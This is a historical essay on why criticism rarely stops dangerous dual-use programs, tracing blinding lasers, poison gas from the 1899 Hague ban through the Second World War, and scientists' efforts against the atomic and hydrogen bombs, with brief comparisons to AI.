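# Why arguments against dangerous dual-use technology programs rarely change them

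## What it means to change a program, and how to tell what caused it

Dual-use technology is knowledge or equipment that has civilian uses but can also be used for weapons or other serious harm. Chlorine disinfects drinking water but can also choke people to death, and ammonium nitrate is used in both fertilizer and explosives. Since the end of the nineteenth century, scientists, officials and campaigners have tried many times to stop or redirect technologies that could kill or maim on a large scale, including poison gas, nuclear weapons, blinding lasers, experiments on dangerous viruses and, most recently, artificial intelligence. The work usually continued, and when it did stop, people disagreed about whether the critics had helped stop it.

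A program is organised work with a budget, staff and a sponsor, rather than an idea or a single experiment. An engineer's sketch of a bridge is an idea, but building the bridge becomes a program once a council has approved the money and hired a contractor. From then on, somebody loses something if it is cancelled.

A moratorium is a temporary halt, and whoever declared it can end it. For example, a town that stops issuing building permits for six months can start again at the next council meeting. Renunciation is a state's decision to give up a weapon without waiting for a treaty or for other states to do the same.

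Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Some activities are hard to check. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from the research group's historical case studies, points out that outsiders would soon recognise a nuclear power plant under construction, but might struggle to tell a data centre that trains an AI from one that updates a search engine.

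### Five outcomes of criticism

When a program comes under criticism, its sponsor may end it by withdrawing the money. The program may pause, usually under a moratorium, with its staff and equipment still in place. The sponsor may redirect it, changing where or how it works but not its main purpose. A government may regulate it, so that the work continues under rules. Or it may go on unchanged.

Real cases don't fit neatly into these categories. Italy banned nuclear power outright. The United States allowed it, but safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build, according to AI Impacts, and rules that costly can come close to a ban. Banning a weapon does not necessarily end the research behind it. Drollette (2014) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the 1995 treaty against blinding lasers did not restrict research on other laser weapons, which continued under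 different names.

### Why programs are hard to change

Secrecy protects a program from argument because people cannot object to work they have not heard of. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) identified ten American laser weapons that could blind people. Two months earlier, a senior Pentagon official had written to two members of Congress that the department had two such systems. The armed services seemed largely unaware of one another's projects.

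By the time critics find out, other people have come to depend on the work. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how economic and political interests build up around a technology once it is in wide use and then defend its expansion. Careers also give people a reason to defend a technology. Climate scientists managed to discourage research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) while the field was small, but AI Impacts doubts that the same disapproval would work on AI, where many people have already built their careers.

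Defenders also say that a rival will develop the technology anyway. This argument is hard for critics to answer because it accepts their main point. If a weapon is as terrible as they say, it would be terrible to face an enemy who alone had it. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on technologies that people held back, describes a version common in debates about AI, in which developers who hold back only leave the technology to less scrupulous ones. The claim is sometimes true, but it usually rests on intelligence that outsiders cannot check, and each side's program then serves as evidence that the other side needs one.

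Some of the benefits are real. In a second report, *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), Human Rights Watch demanded a ban on lasers that attack the eyes but wanted to exempt rangefinders and target designators, which help armies hit military targets more precisely. American officials used the overlap between the two kinds of laser to argue against the ban, saying it would expose soldiers to war-crimes charges whenever an ordinary rangefinder accidentally injured someone's eyes. The timing and distribution of gains and losses also help a program's defenders. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms are delayed and spread across everybody.

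### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why even sound warnings about a technology tend to have no effect. While a technology is young enough to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (both quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

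The effects of a new technology are hard to foresee because its design is still changing and the effects appear only once people build it in quantity and arrange their lives around it. Those arrangements then make the technology expensive to change. For example, governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before they made manufacturers clean up the exhaust.

As a general law, the dilemma is false. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds a good deal of success, for reasons that differ from case to case. A novel factory often emits familiar pollutants, so regulators can judge the danger without fully understanding the factory. In civil aviation, rare accidents are hard to predict, but a limited number of competent organisations run standardised equipment with several layers of protection. Knowledge of a risk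 and power over it can therefore vary separately. Collingridge himself proposed ways out of the dilemma, advising governments to keep several technical options open, to prefer many small installations to a few enormous ones, and to favour decisions they could later correct.

Only half of his scheme fits weapons well. Weapons are meant to cause harm, so a critic can often say at the outset exactly what one will do to a human body, but can't yet show whether armies will use it widely or rivals will copy it. The half that fits well is about the difficulty of removing a technology later. Once units have trained to use a weapon and factories are paid to make it, it is much harder to remove than a prototype.

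### Judging whether an argument caused a change

When a program stops after critics object to it, the easiest way to check whether they stopped it is to look at the order of events. An objection that reached nobody before the decision cannot have caused it. Passing this check proves little, because critics of a major weapon often start early and keep going for years, so some protest will precede almost any cancellation.

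Records of the decision are better evidence of why a program changed than press statements or memoirs, and the best records are papers written beforehand for the people who had to decide. Press statements and memoirs come later, and their authors can choose which of several true reasons to mention. An army may prefer to say that a weapon was too heavy than to admit that it gave way to protesters, while campaigners prefer to credit the protests.

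Explanations for a program's cancellation can differ widely, as they did after the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser in the autumn of 1995. In The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*, the department's spokesman said the weapon had little value and required a backpack so heavy that a soldier could carry nothing else. An Army manager quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* instead blamed the public stigma of laser weapons and attention from groups opposed to them.

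Judging whether an objection changed a program also requires asking what would probably have happened without it. Armies often drop laser weapons, so one more dropped laser is weak evidence that an objection worked. Some estimates cited by Human Rights Watch put US spending on battlefield lasers at more than $400 million by 1995, and the country had not fully fielded one. More recently, Military Times' *The US Army is already ditching its most powerful laser weapon yet* (2026) reports that the Army abandoned plans to turn a 300-kilowatt, truck-mounted laser into a "program of record", meaning an established purchase with its own place in the budget. The Army had signed an agreement in 2023 worth up to $220.8 million for four prototypes. The laser was meant for use against cruise missiles, drones and munitions, so the argument against blinding soldiers hardly applied to it.

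The last check is for other causes present at the same time, and there are usually several. Human Rights Watch had an incentive to blame the American laser programs' troubles on moral concern, but it also listed technical limits, competing priorities, disagreement about the threat and a lack of central direction. One way to separate these causes is to compare the program with a sister program that faced the same objection but didn't share the other weaknesses.

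### The C-CLAW laser

The US Army's Close Combat Laser Assault Weapon, or C-CLAW, is a small case for trying these checks. The Army developed it in the early 1980s, under a program called Roadrunner, to sweep a battlefield with low-power laser beams and blind optical equipment such as tank periscopes at a range of 1.6 kilometres. According to *Blinding-ray cancelled* (1984), an Associated Press report carried in The Press, an Army spokesman insisted that the Army was not designing it to blind people. But the project's designers said the beam would permanently blind any soldier who looked into it, and engineers predicted that it could blind hundreds in a single battle.

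The Army decided to end the project in December 1983 and confirmed this the following February, so some accounts date the cancellation to 1983 and others to 1984. Accounts also give different reasons for it. In 1984 the spokesman said that C-CLAW had apparently not survived the Army's "prioritising of research projects". Five years later Lee Buchanan, a senior scientist at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, recalled in Deseret News' *Buck Rogers type laser gun unlikely in foreseeable future researcher says* that it was so big it needed a flatbed truck, and that its performance was "touchy". Human Rights Watch's first report, relying on a 1992 *New Scientist* article, also attributed the cancellation to excessive weight. But an August 1989 wire story, Los Angeles Times' *Army Reportedly Set to Test Secret Battlefield Laser*, states that the Army cancelled Roadrunner "after public outcry"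 over a weapon meant to destroy eyesight.

Priorities, weight and poor performance are compatible explanations, since an army ranking its projects will tend to place a bulky and unreliable weapon low. The outcry is harder to believe, because the claim rests on one sentence written more than five years afterwards, which names no organisation or protest. The report from February 1984 mentions no campaign either. It does record that some defence industry officials were privately reluctant to build the laser because they feared the public's reaction, which suggests that the reaction had not yet come. Fear of a future scandal can still affect a decision and leave few written records, so a moral objection may have played some part even without a campaign.

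A sister program suggests that the objection to blinding played only a small part in ending C-CLAW. Advanced development of Stingray, a laser for the Bradley armoured vehicle, began in 1982, and the Army kept paying for it after C-CLAW ended. Stingray could also injure eyes, and an unnamed defence official said in 1989 that at higher power it would do "tremendous damage". If the objection to blinding had been enough to end C-CLAW, it should have ended Stingray as well. Stingray was small enough to ride on a fighting vehicle, which favours the technical explanation. But it was also classified, so the Army may have had less reason to worry about press coverage. C-CLAW most likely ended because of its own defects, though none of these accounts quotes the Army's decision papers, which could change that conclusion.

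C-CLAW ended, but the Army's wider effort to disable enemy sights with lasers, which could also injure the eyes of soldiers using those sights, continued with smaller devices. Whether this counts as a cancellation or a redirection depends on whether the program is defined as C-CLAW alone or as the wider effort.

### Candidate causes

Scholars have proposed several general explanations of why some dangerous programs change and most do not. Seven recur often enough to need testing against the cases:

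- Low military utility: armed forces let a weapon go when, in their own judgement, it adds little to what they can already do.
- Verification: states accept limits when they can check that others are keeping them.
- Shock events: an accident, attack or disclosure makes a danger visible and puts it on the political agenda.
- Institutional interests: a program lasts as long as the agencies, companies and laboratories around it gain from it.
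- Stigma: people come to share a belief that using or owning a weapon is disgraceful, whatever its utility.
- Insider access: critics who work in a program, or advise those who control it, succeed where outside campaigners fail.
- Timing: an objection works best before money, careers and military plans depend on the technology.

Events and arguments can overlap as causes. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite the 2011 Fukushima accident, but says it cannot tell how much such events change opinion and how much they just give existing opponents a memorable example.

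### The problem with famous cases

Any test depends on which cases it includes, and the famous ones are a biased sample. Maas argues that people remember frightening new weapons and failed treaties but largely forget technologies that nobody built. The essay's long list of forgotten cases includes radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered. Anyone who knows only cases like the hydrogen bomb will think that programs almost never stop.

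Programs may stop fairly often, but rarely because of arguments. Many entries on the list ended over cost, bureaucratic infighting or doubts that the technology would work, and Maas attributes only a few to real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion. It is also hard to know who was ever seriously tempted to pursue these technologies. A government that drops a weapon it never much wanted hasn't shown much restraint, and AI Impacts treats this uncertainty as the biggest reason to doubt its own examples.

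Studying only successes can also make a factor seem decisive when it is not. Stigma, for example, might appear in every case where a weapon was abandoned but be just as strong where the weapon was kept. The surviving evidence favours campaigners, who publish their letters and count their marches, over advisers, who may talk a minister out of a project in private and leave no record.

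## Poison gas from the 1899 ban to the Second World War

Governments banned shells filled with poison gas before any army had a working one. In 1899, at the Russian emperor's invitation, delegates from 26 states met at The Hague to discuss limits on armaments and the conduct of war. Most accepted the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, reproduced by the ICRC, which banned the use of projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". This was a ban before use, a rule against a weapon that armies have not yet used widely.

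The 1899 declaration covered only the use of projectiles to release gas. It did not restrict other methods of release, nor did it restrict research, manufacture or storage. It bound the parties only in wars among themselves, and it stopped applying once a state outside the agreement joined either side.

Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer and historian of sea power, cast the only vote against the 1899 ban. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (Holls, 1900) gives Mahan's three reasons. First, gas shells were not yet in practical use, so delegates could not know whether they would be decisive or would cause needless injury. Second, people had once condemned firearms and torpedoes as cruel too, and armed forces now used both without scruple. Third, Mahan thought it illogical to be "tender about asphyxiating men with gas" when a navy could lawfully sink an ironclad at midnight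 and drown four or five hundred sailors.

Mahan's first reason leaves critics facing Collingridge's dilemma, because if nobody can judge a weapon until it exists, they can judge it only when it is already hard to remove. His government kept to his view. In 1907 Davis, an American official preparing for the next Hague conference, repeated Mahan's reasons in *Working Memoranda (The Rules of War on Land)* and reported that nobody had even experimented with such a weapon. Davis favoured dropping the ban if other delegations reopened the subject, but thought the matter too unimportant to raise. Britain had made its 1899 vote conditional on unanimity and joined the ban only in August 1907, as a notice held by its foreign ministry shows (FCDO, 1907).

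The gas ban passed easily because it required governments to give up so little. The same conference almost unanimously rejected a Russian proposal to limit naval guns and armour, and it sent limits on the size of armies back to governments for "further study". Delegates outlawed expanding bullets, which Britain was already using, but Britain and the United States refused to accept that rule.

During the argument over bullets, Captain William Crozier, another American delegate, warned of the "danger in attempting to cover a principle by the specification of details". A designer could invent a crueller bullet that the wording did not cover. The gas declaration had the same flaw because it applied only to projectiles.

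### Chlorine at Ypres

By the end of 1914 machine guns and artillery had driven both sides on the Western Front into trenches, and neither could break through. Both sides tried gas. French soldiers fired tear-gas grenades from August 1914, and German gunners fired shells containing irritants at the British in October and at the Russians in January 1915. None of this had much effect, according to the encyclopedia article *Gas Warfare* (1914-1918-online, 2016).

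Fritz Haber, who directed a chemistry institute in Berlin, was already famous for turning nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which is used to make both fertilizer and explosives. Jones recounts in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* that Haber proposed a simpler method, releasing chlorine from cylinders and letting the wind carry it over the enemy's trenches. Two senior German commanders objected on moral and military grounds, but the chief of the general staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, went ahead anyway. The Germans believed that the Allies lacked the chemical industry to respond with gas of their own.

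On 22 April 1915 German troops released about 150 tons of chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres. *One hundred years of chemical warfare*, a collection of historical essays, reports at least 1,000 dead and 4,000 injured, while some accounts give 5,000 dead. The cloud opened a gap in the Allied line, but German commanders had set only tactical goals for the attack and failed to exploit the gap. *Innocence Slaughtered*, another collection, says they never achieved the same surprise again.

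German officials defended the attack by arguing that the 1899 declaration covered projectiles, not cylinders. This was a weak defence, because the Hague rules on land warfare separately prohibited poison. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* treats the gas declaration as one expression of that older prohibition, and Friedrich and James, in *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I*, conclude that Germany's use of gas broke international law. The declaration probably affected how officials justified the attack more than it affected the choice of weapon. Haber had reason enough to choose cylinders because gas shells had already failed and chlorine was plentiful.

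Germany believed the Allies could not reply with gas until 25 September 1915, five months after Ypres, when the British released chlorine at Loos using Haber's method. Bunsen-Magazin's *Haber at 150* (2019) says the moral outrage over Ypres was immediate but short-lived, and that both sides eventually called gas a "humane weapon". Haber's institute turned entirely to gas research and from 1916 reported directly to the army's high command, according to the Max Planck Society's *Science in the First World War*. Ertl, in *Fritz Haber and His Institute*, quotes the maxim Haber used to justify this work: "In peace for mankind, in war for the fatherland."

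In July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin and eyes and can injure people days after an attack. By the end of the war about a third of the shells that American gunners fired in France contained gas. DIIS's *One hundred years of chemical weapons*, from a Danish research institute, puts the war's total at 1.3 million gas casualties, including more than 90,000 deaths. Much of that total is uncertain. 1914-1918-online lists only four countries with dependable data, and even those figures are estimates:

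| Country | Gas casualties, killed and wounded |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 186,000 |
| France | 130,000 |
| Germany | 107,000 |
| United States | 73,000 |
| Total | 496,000 |

Gas injured far more people than it killed. According to British army statistics, which historians now dispute, only about 3 percent of gas casualties died. Defenders of gas used this figure throughout the 1920s to argue that it was kinder than high explosive, although doctors still knew little about its lasting effects on survivors.

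### A ban on use only

After the First World War, military experts still advised that nobody could control gas, and politicians who had to answer to the public overruled them. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) traces this pattern through the League of Nations. In 1920 the League's commission of military officers concluded that gas was cruel, but no more so than some other common methods of war. The officers also ruled out banning laboratory research, and thought that limits on peacetime production would not prevent wartime use.

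At a conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, experts from the five main naval powers reached much the same conclusion. They favored a ban only on using gas against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American delegation instead proposed banning all use of gas in war, and the other four governments agreed. The resulting treaty never took effect, because France objected to its rules on submarines and refused to ratify it.

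Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician who had helped design the League, instead wanted scientists to publish their discoveries about war gases, so that no country could gain an advantage by surprise. The League's committee on intellectual cooperation replied that it knew no way to persuade them. Cecil then secured a smaller inquiry, which consulted chemists and bacteriologists and reported in 1924 that nobody had solved the problem of protecting civilians. The League never officially released the report.

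The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, came out of a conference on the arms trade. The United States proposed banning the export of gases intended for war. Countries without a large chemical industry objected that the producers would keep their gas while everyone else went without. Delegates also had to distinguish gases meant for war from the same substances sold to industry. A ban on use avoided both difficulties, and at Poland's suggestion it also covered bacteriological weapons.

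The compromise still let governments develop, make and stockpile gas, and the Protocol provided no verification. Its parties made promises only to one another, so it did not protect countries outside the agreement, colonies or rebel groups. Many governments also added reservations, or formal limits on what they accepted, that freed them from the ban if an enemy or an enemy's ally used gas first. In practice, the Protocol was a promise not to start gas warfare against another party, and preparing to retaliate became a respectable reason for having a gas program.

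### How the US Senate came to drop the Protocol

The United States had led the campaign for a ban but did not ratify the Protocol until 1975. The Senate had approved the Washington treaty, which had almost the same wording on gas, by 72 votes to none in March 1922, seven weeks after it was signed. The Protocol did not reach the Senate floor until December 1926, nearly eighteen months after its signing, which gave its opponents time to organise.

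The most determined opponent was the Army's Chemical Warfare Service. The War Department had created it in 1918 to research, produce and supply gas, and a ban threatened its reason for existing. Its chief, General Amos Fries, sought commercial support by advertising the peacetime products of its research, such as insecticides and dyes. At least 500 members of the American Chemical Society had served in the wartime service, and the society lobbied every senator. It argued that gas was effective, that it was more humane than the alternatives and that nations would use any weapon that worked. Edgar Fahs Smith, a chemist who had chaired the chemical weapons subcommittee at the Washington conference, visited President Calvin Coolidge and spoke against the Protocol.

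Veterans joined the campaign, including some who had been under gas attack. *U.S. Ratification Failure*, an online exhibit, quotes the American Legion's legislative committee calling gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". In the Senate, James Wadsworth, chairman of the Military Affairs Committee, argued the Chemical Warfare Service's case, and Joseph Ransdell of Louisiana spoke for the industrial chemists. David Reed, a former artillery officer, revived Mahan's comparison by asking whether disabling an enemy with gas for a while was not more merciful than blowing him up. After three days the State Department saw no hope of a two-thirds majority and withdrew the Protocol without a vote.

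The administration's carelessness helped the lobbyists. Officials had not enlisted the War and Navy Departments, though both were inclined to support the Protocol, and Coolidge left it out of his annual message to Congress the same week. Senators also had legitimate reasons to hesitate, because the Protocol covered many more countries than the five-power treaty and had no means of enforcement.

Even so, comparing 1922 with 1926 is a good way to isolate the effect of organised interests. The Chemical Warfare Service existed both times and the ban was nearly identical, but in 1922 the Service's supporters had only seven weeks to act. Most Americans seem to have disapproved of gas both times, but few pressed their senators about it, while the chemists and the Service had jobs, budgets and professional pride at stake.

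### Why armies in Europe held back

Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties to the Protocol. Japan used gas in China from 1937. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. *Primary Documents*, a collection of First World War texts, notes that Japan and the United States were the only major powers that did not ratify the Protocol before the Second World War.

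In 1939 many Europeans expected gas attacks on their cities, and Britain had issued masks to its whole population. Yet the armies fighting in Europe hardly used gas over the next six years. A general horror of gas cannot explain Germany's restraint, since its government used gas to murder Jews and others in extermination camps.

Fear of retaliation is the most common explanation. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that the threat of enemy reprisal, rather than international disapproval, restrains armed forces in the heat of war. Italy and Japan fit this explanation well, as does President Franklin Roosevelt's public promise in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first but would retaliate if an enemy did. Germany had nerve gases that the Allies lacked, but Otto Ambros, a chemical industry executive, said after the war that he had warned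 Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had them too. He said this as a defendant, so it is weaker evidence than a document from the time would be.

British papers from the war are better evidence, and they support both fear of retaliation and low military utility as explanations. In 1940 Britain prepared to use gas against German troops if they landed on its beaches, although it was a party to the Protocol. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of using gas against Germany, and dismissed moral objections to a weapon that everyone had used in the previous war. The planners advised against it, mainly because they doubted that gas would be decisive and expected Germany to retaliate.

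Lack of preparation explains why the main powers did not use gas early in the Second World War better than it explains why they did not use it later. In 1939 no major power had prepared fully for a long gas war, and gas was of little use in Germany's fast-moving campaigns because it could contaminate ground that German troops had to cross. By 1944 the main powers had large stocks and still did not use them.

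Many officers also disliked gas because it depended on the weather, burdened their own troops with masks and protective clothing, and did not fit the kind of war they had trained for. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that these military cultures explain the restraint better than the Protocol does. But officers had disliked gas in 1915 too, and Falkenhayn had overruled them.

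Richard Price, another political scientist, makes the main case for stigma in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He argues that the Hague declaration mattered even though it failed in 1915, because it had set gas apart from other weapons before armies depended on it. From then on, governments that used gas felt they had to make excuses, as Germany did with its cylinders. In the 1920s, even the gas lobby's warnings about future attacks helped strengthen the stigma by making gas seem uniquely terrifying.

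Price also points out that fear of retaliation did not stop either side from bombing cities, so it cannot fully explain why they avoided gas. In his view, the armies' unreadiness to use gas is not an independent explanation either, since they had neglected it partly because of its bad reputation.

Critics of Price can reply that stigma gave little protection to people who could not retaliate, and that British leaders were willing to ignore it when they feared invasion. His account of why armies were unready for gas warfare is also hard to test, since an army might have neglected gas because masks had made it less useful. The difference between gas and bombing also has another explanation. Limits on bombing required pilots to distinguish military targets from the houses around them, which they often could not do, so each side could accuse the other of breaking the rules first. Scharre and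 Lamberth note that a rule as simple as "no gas" makes clear what everyone expects of one another. On this view, the old ban made the threat of retaliation more effective by giving both sides a clear limit.

The war against Japan is a better test of stigma, because by 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate against Americans and the United States had never ratified the Protocol. American bombers were burning Japanese cities, yet American troops did not use gas even against defenders in caves and tunnels. In May 1945 General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, suggested using it against them. He thought gas no less humane than flamethrowers and described public opinion as an obstacle that the government could deal with. The United States had still not used gas when Japan surrendered in August. Stigma seems to have made gas politically risky for American leaders, but Marshall's proposal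 suggests that they might have accepted that risk in a longer war. The evidence that fear of reprisal prevented the use of gas is stronger in Europe, where both sides could retaliate.

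## Scientists against the atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1945 to 1950

The Manhattan Project, the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs, began partly because scientists asked for it. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, wrote a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, urging President Roosevelt to act before Germany could build one. By late 1944 the Germans had clearly given up trying to build a bomb, but the American work continued at full speed.

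Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, he explained that the work lost its purpose for him once Germany was no longer a rival. He had also been shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real aim was to subdue the Soviet Union. Many colleagues who had shared his fear of Germany stayed. The reason they gave him most often was that they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or worried about their careers.

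Rotblat's departure may not have been purely a protest. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, relays biographer Andrew Brown's argument that Rotblat was partly pushed out. The head of the British team had diplomatic reasons to remove non-British members, and Rotblat had kept his Polish nationality.

The project's managers had their own reasons to continue. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, quotes Groves's record of a March 1945 conversation with the under secretary of war. Groves said that flinching from using the bomb would ruin the reputation of everyone who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not "the necessity for going ahead".

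### The Franck Report

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had solved their main problems by 1945 and had more time to discuss what would follow. Seven of them formed a committee under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had served in Haber's gas unit in the First World War. In June, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) warned the government that it could not keep the bomb to itself, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics and no country could monopolize the world's uranium. The report added that a larger stockpile would not make Americans safe, because a surprise attack could still destroy their crowded cities.

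The committee predicted that a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" unless governments agreed on international control. It said other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the prediction.

Franck's group therefore proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, and then offering to renounce it if others did the same. If Japan still would not surrender, the United States might use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public. The group argued that even readers who thought international control was hopeless should want to delay revealing the bomb, because secrecy would lengthen the American lead. It cited poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled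 but not used, as a precedent for restraint.

But the decision was already well advanced. On 1 June the Interim Committee, a group of officials and science administrators advising Secretary of War Henry Stimson, had recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. Arthur Compton, the Chicago laboratory's director, attached a note complaining that the scientists had ignored the lives the bomb might save, though they had discussed this and argued that the loss of international trust might outweigh it.

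Stimson's panel of scientific advisers answered four days later. Its members were Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the panel could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Franck's group had wanted a demonstration mainly to make an arms agreement possible, but the panel judged the idea by whether it would end the war. The panel also disclaimed any "special competence" in political and military problems, although it had just recommended military use.

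The Interim Committee reaffirmed its recommendation on 21 June. Stimson may never have read the Franck Report, but *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) includes a memorandum of 26 June in which an assistant summarised the report's arguments for him. The next day Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, argued in a paper of his own for giving Japan a preliminary warning, but neither document changed the plan.

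### Szilard's petition

Szilard tried to reach the president directly. His first petition asked for a ban on using atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war", and 59 people in Chicago signed it. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* reproduces that version and notes that he never submitted it, but rewrote it to attract more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. It asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities himself even if those conditions were met.

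Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed this version, dated 17 July 1945. The museum counts another 67 signatures at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, where the authorities stopped the petition as a security risk. The physicist Edward Teller took a copy to Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him not to circulate it, saying that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

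Groves insisted that Szilard's petition go through official channels. According to the museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), it went from Compton to an Army officer and then to Groves, who did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition and studied these lists, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate.

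The petition did not sway Truman because it never reached him. It is unclear whether it could have persuaded him if it had. Burr quotes the historian Robert Norris, who describes Truman's choice as "a decision not to override previous plans to use the bomb". Critics needed him to interrupt a plan that his senior advisers supported, in the middle of a war.

### The hydrogen bomb before the Soviet test

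Atomic bombs release energy by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which scientists then called the Super, would use a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Deuterium was cheap, and designers could make the explosion larger by adding more of it, in principle without limit.

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows that most of the main participants in the dispute over the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, changed their minds. During the war Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on it. In September 1945 Stimson's scientific panel opposed it, and Compton wrote that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the disaster its use would cause. After negotiations on international control of atomic energy failed in late 1946, Fermi and Compton supported the Super again, and Oppenheimer went along uneasily.

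Even so, little work went into the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. Teller, its most persistent advocate, later counted only three senior physicists who had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a combined total of about eleven months. The armed forces had not asked for the weapon.

In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. Los Alamos had assumed that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb until 1952. The Atomic Energy Commission was the civilian agency that ran the American program. Lewis Strauss, one of its five members, called for an effort on the scale of the wartime project. Lawrence and another Berkeley physicist, Luis Alvarez, told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that they feared America might lose a war. The Commission asked its scientific advisers what to do.

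### The General Advisory Committee's report

The advisers met in Washington from 28 to 30 October 1949, with Oppenheimer as chairman. The other members present were Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics; James Conant, the president of Harvard; Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech; Cyril Smith, a metallurgist; Hartley Rowe, an engineer and fruit-company executive; and Oliver Buckley, the director of Bell Laboratories. The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had signed the Franck Report, but Lawrence and Alvarez now counted him as a supporter of the hydrogen bomb.

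The eight advisers were insider critics, and none of them opposed nuclear weapons in general. Oppenheimer and Fermi had endorsed the use of the atomic bomb in 1945, as had Conant, who sat on the Interim Committee. Some of the eight had not made up their minds about the hydrogen bomb before the meeting. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had told Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". According to the diary of the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, Conant objected on moral grounds on the Saturday of the meeting, while Rabi disagreed with him and Fermi thought the country had to explore the weapon. By Sunday all eight opposed an all-out program.

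The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that the only way to find out whether the Super would work was to build and explode one, and perhaps several. The bomb would probably need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen made in reactors using neutrons that could otherwise produce material for fission bombs. The members could not tell whether the Super would destroy a given area more cheaply than fission bombs. They still gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years.

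The committee argued that the Super was too large for most military purposes. It might have hundreds of times the force of existing bombs and devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would kill vast numbers of civilians. A smaller version would have no economic advantage over a fission bomb. If the Soviet Union used a Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large atomic stockpile. To offer the armed forces a substitute, the committee recommended studying how to produce more fission material and developing atomic weapons for the battlefield.

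The members disagreed about what the country should promise, so they attached two statements. Six of them, all but Fermi and Rabi, wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and "should never be produced". They wanted an unconditional commitment, to set an example by limiting "the totality of war". Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments could probably detect a foreign test, so the pledge could be partly verified even without inspectors. The detection of the Soviet bomb a few weeks earlier made this plausible.

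Oppenheimer later tried to present the advice as opposing only a crash program. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* records that under questioning at his 1954 security hearing he conceded that the statement he signed "opposed the program".

### Truman's decision

Three of the five Atomic Energy Commission members, including Lilienthal, opposed the hydrogen bomb, while Strauss and Gordon Dean supported it. In a November memorandum reproduced in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the commission told Truman that it could not make the final decision. Truman referred the matter to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson.

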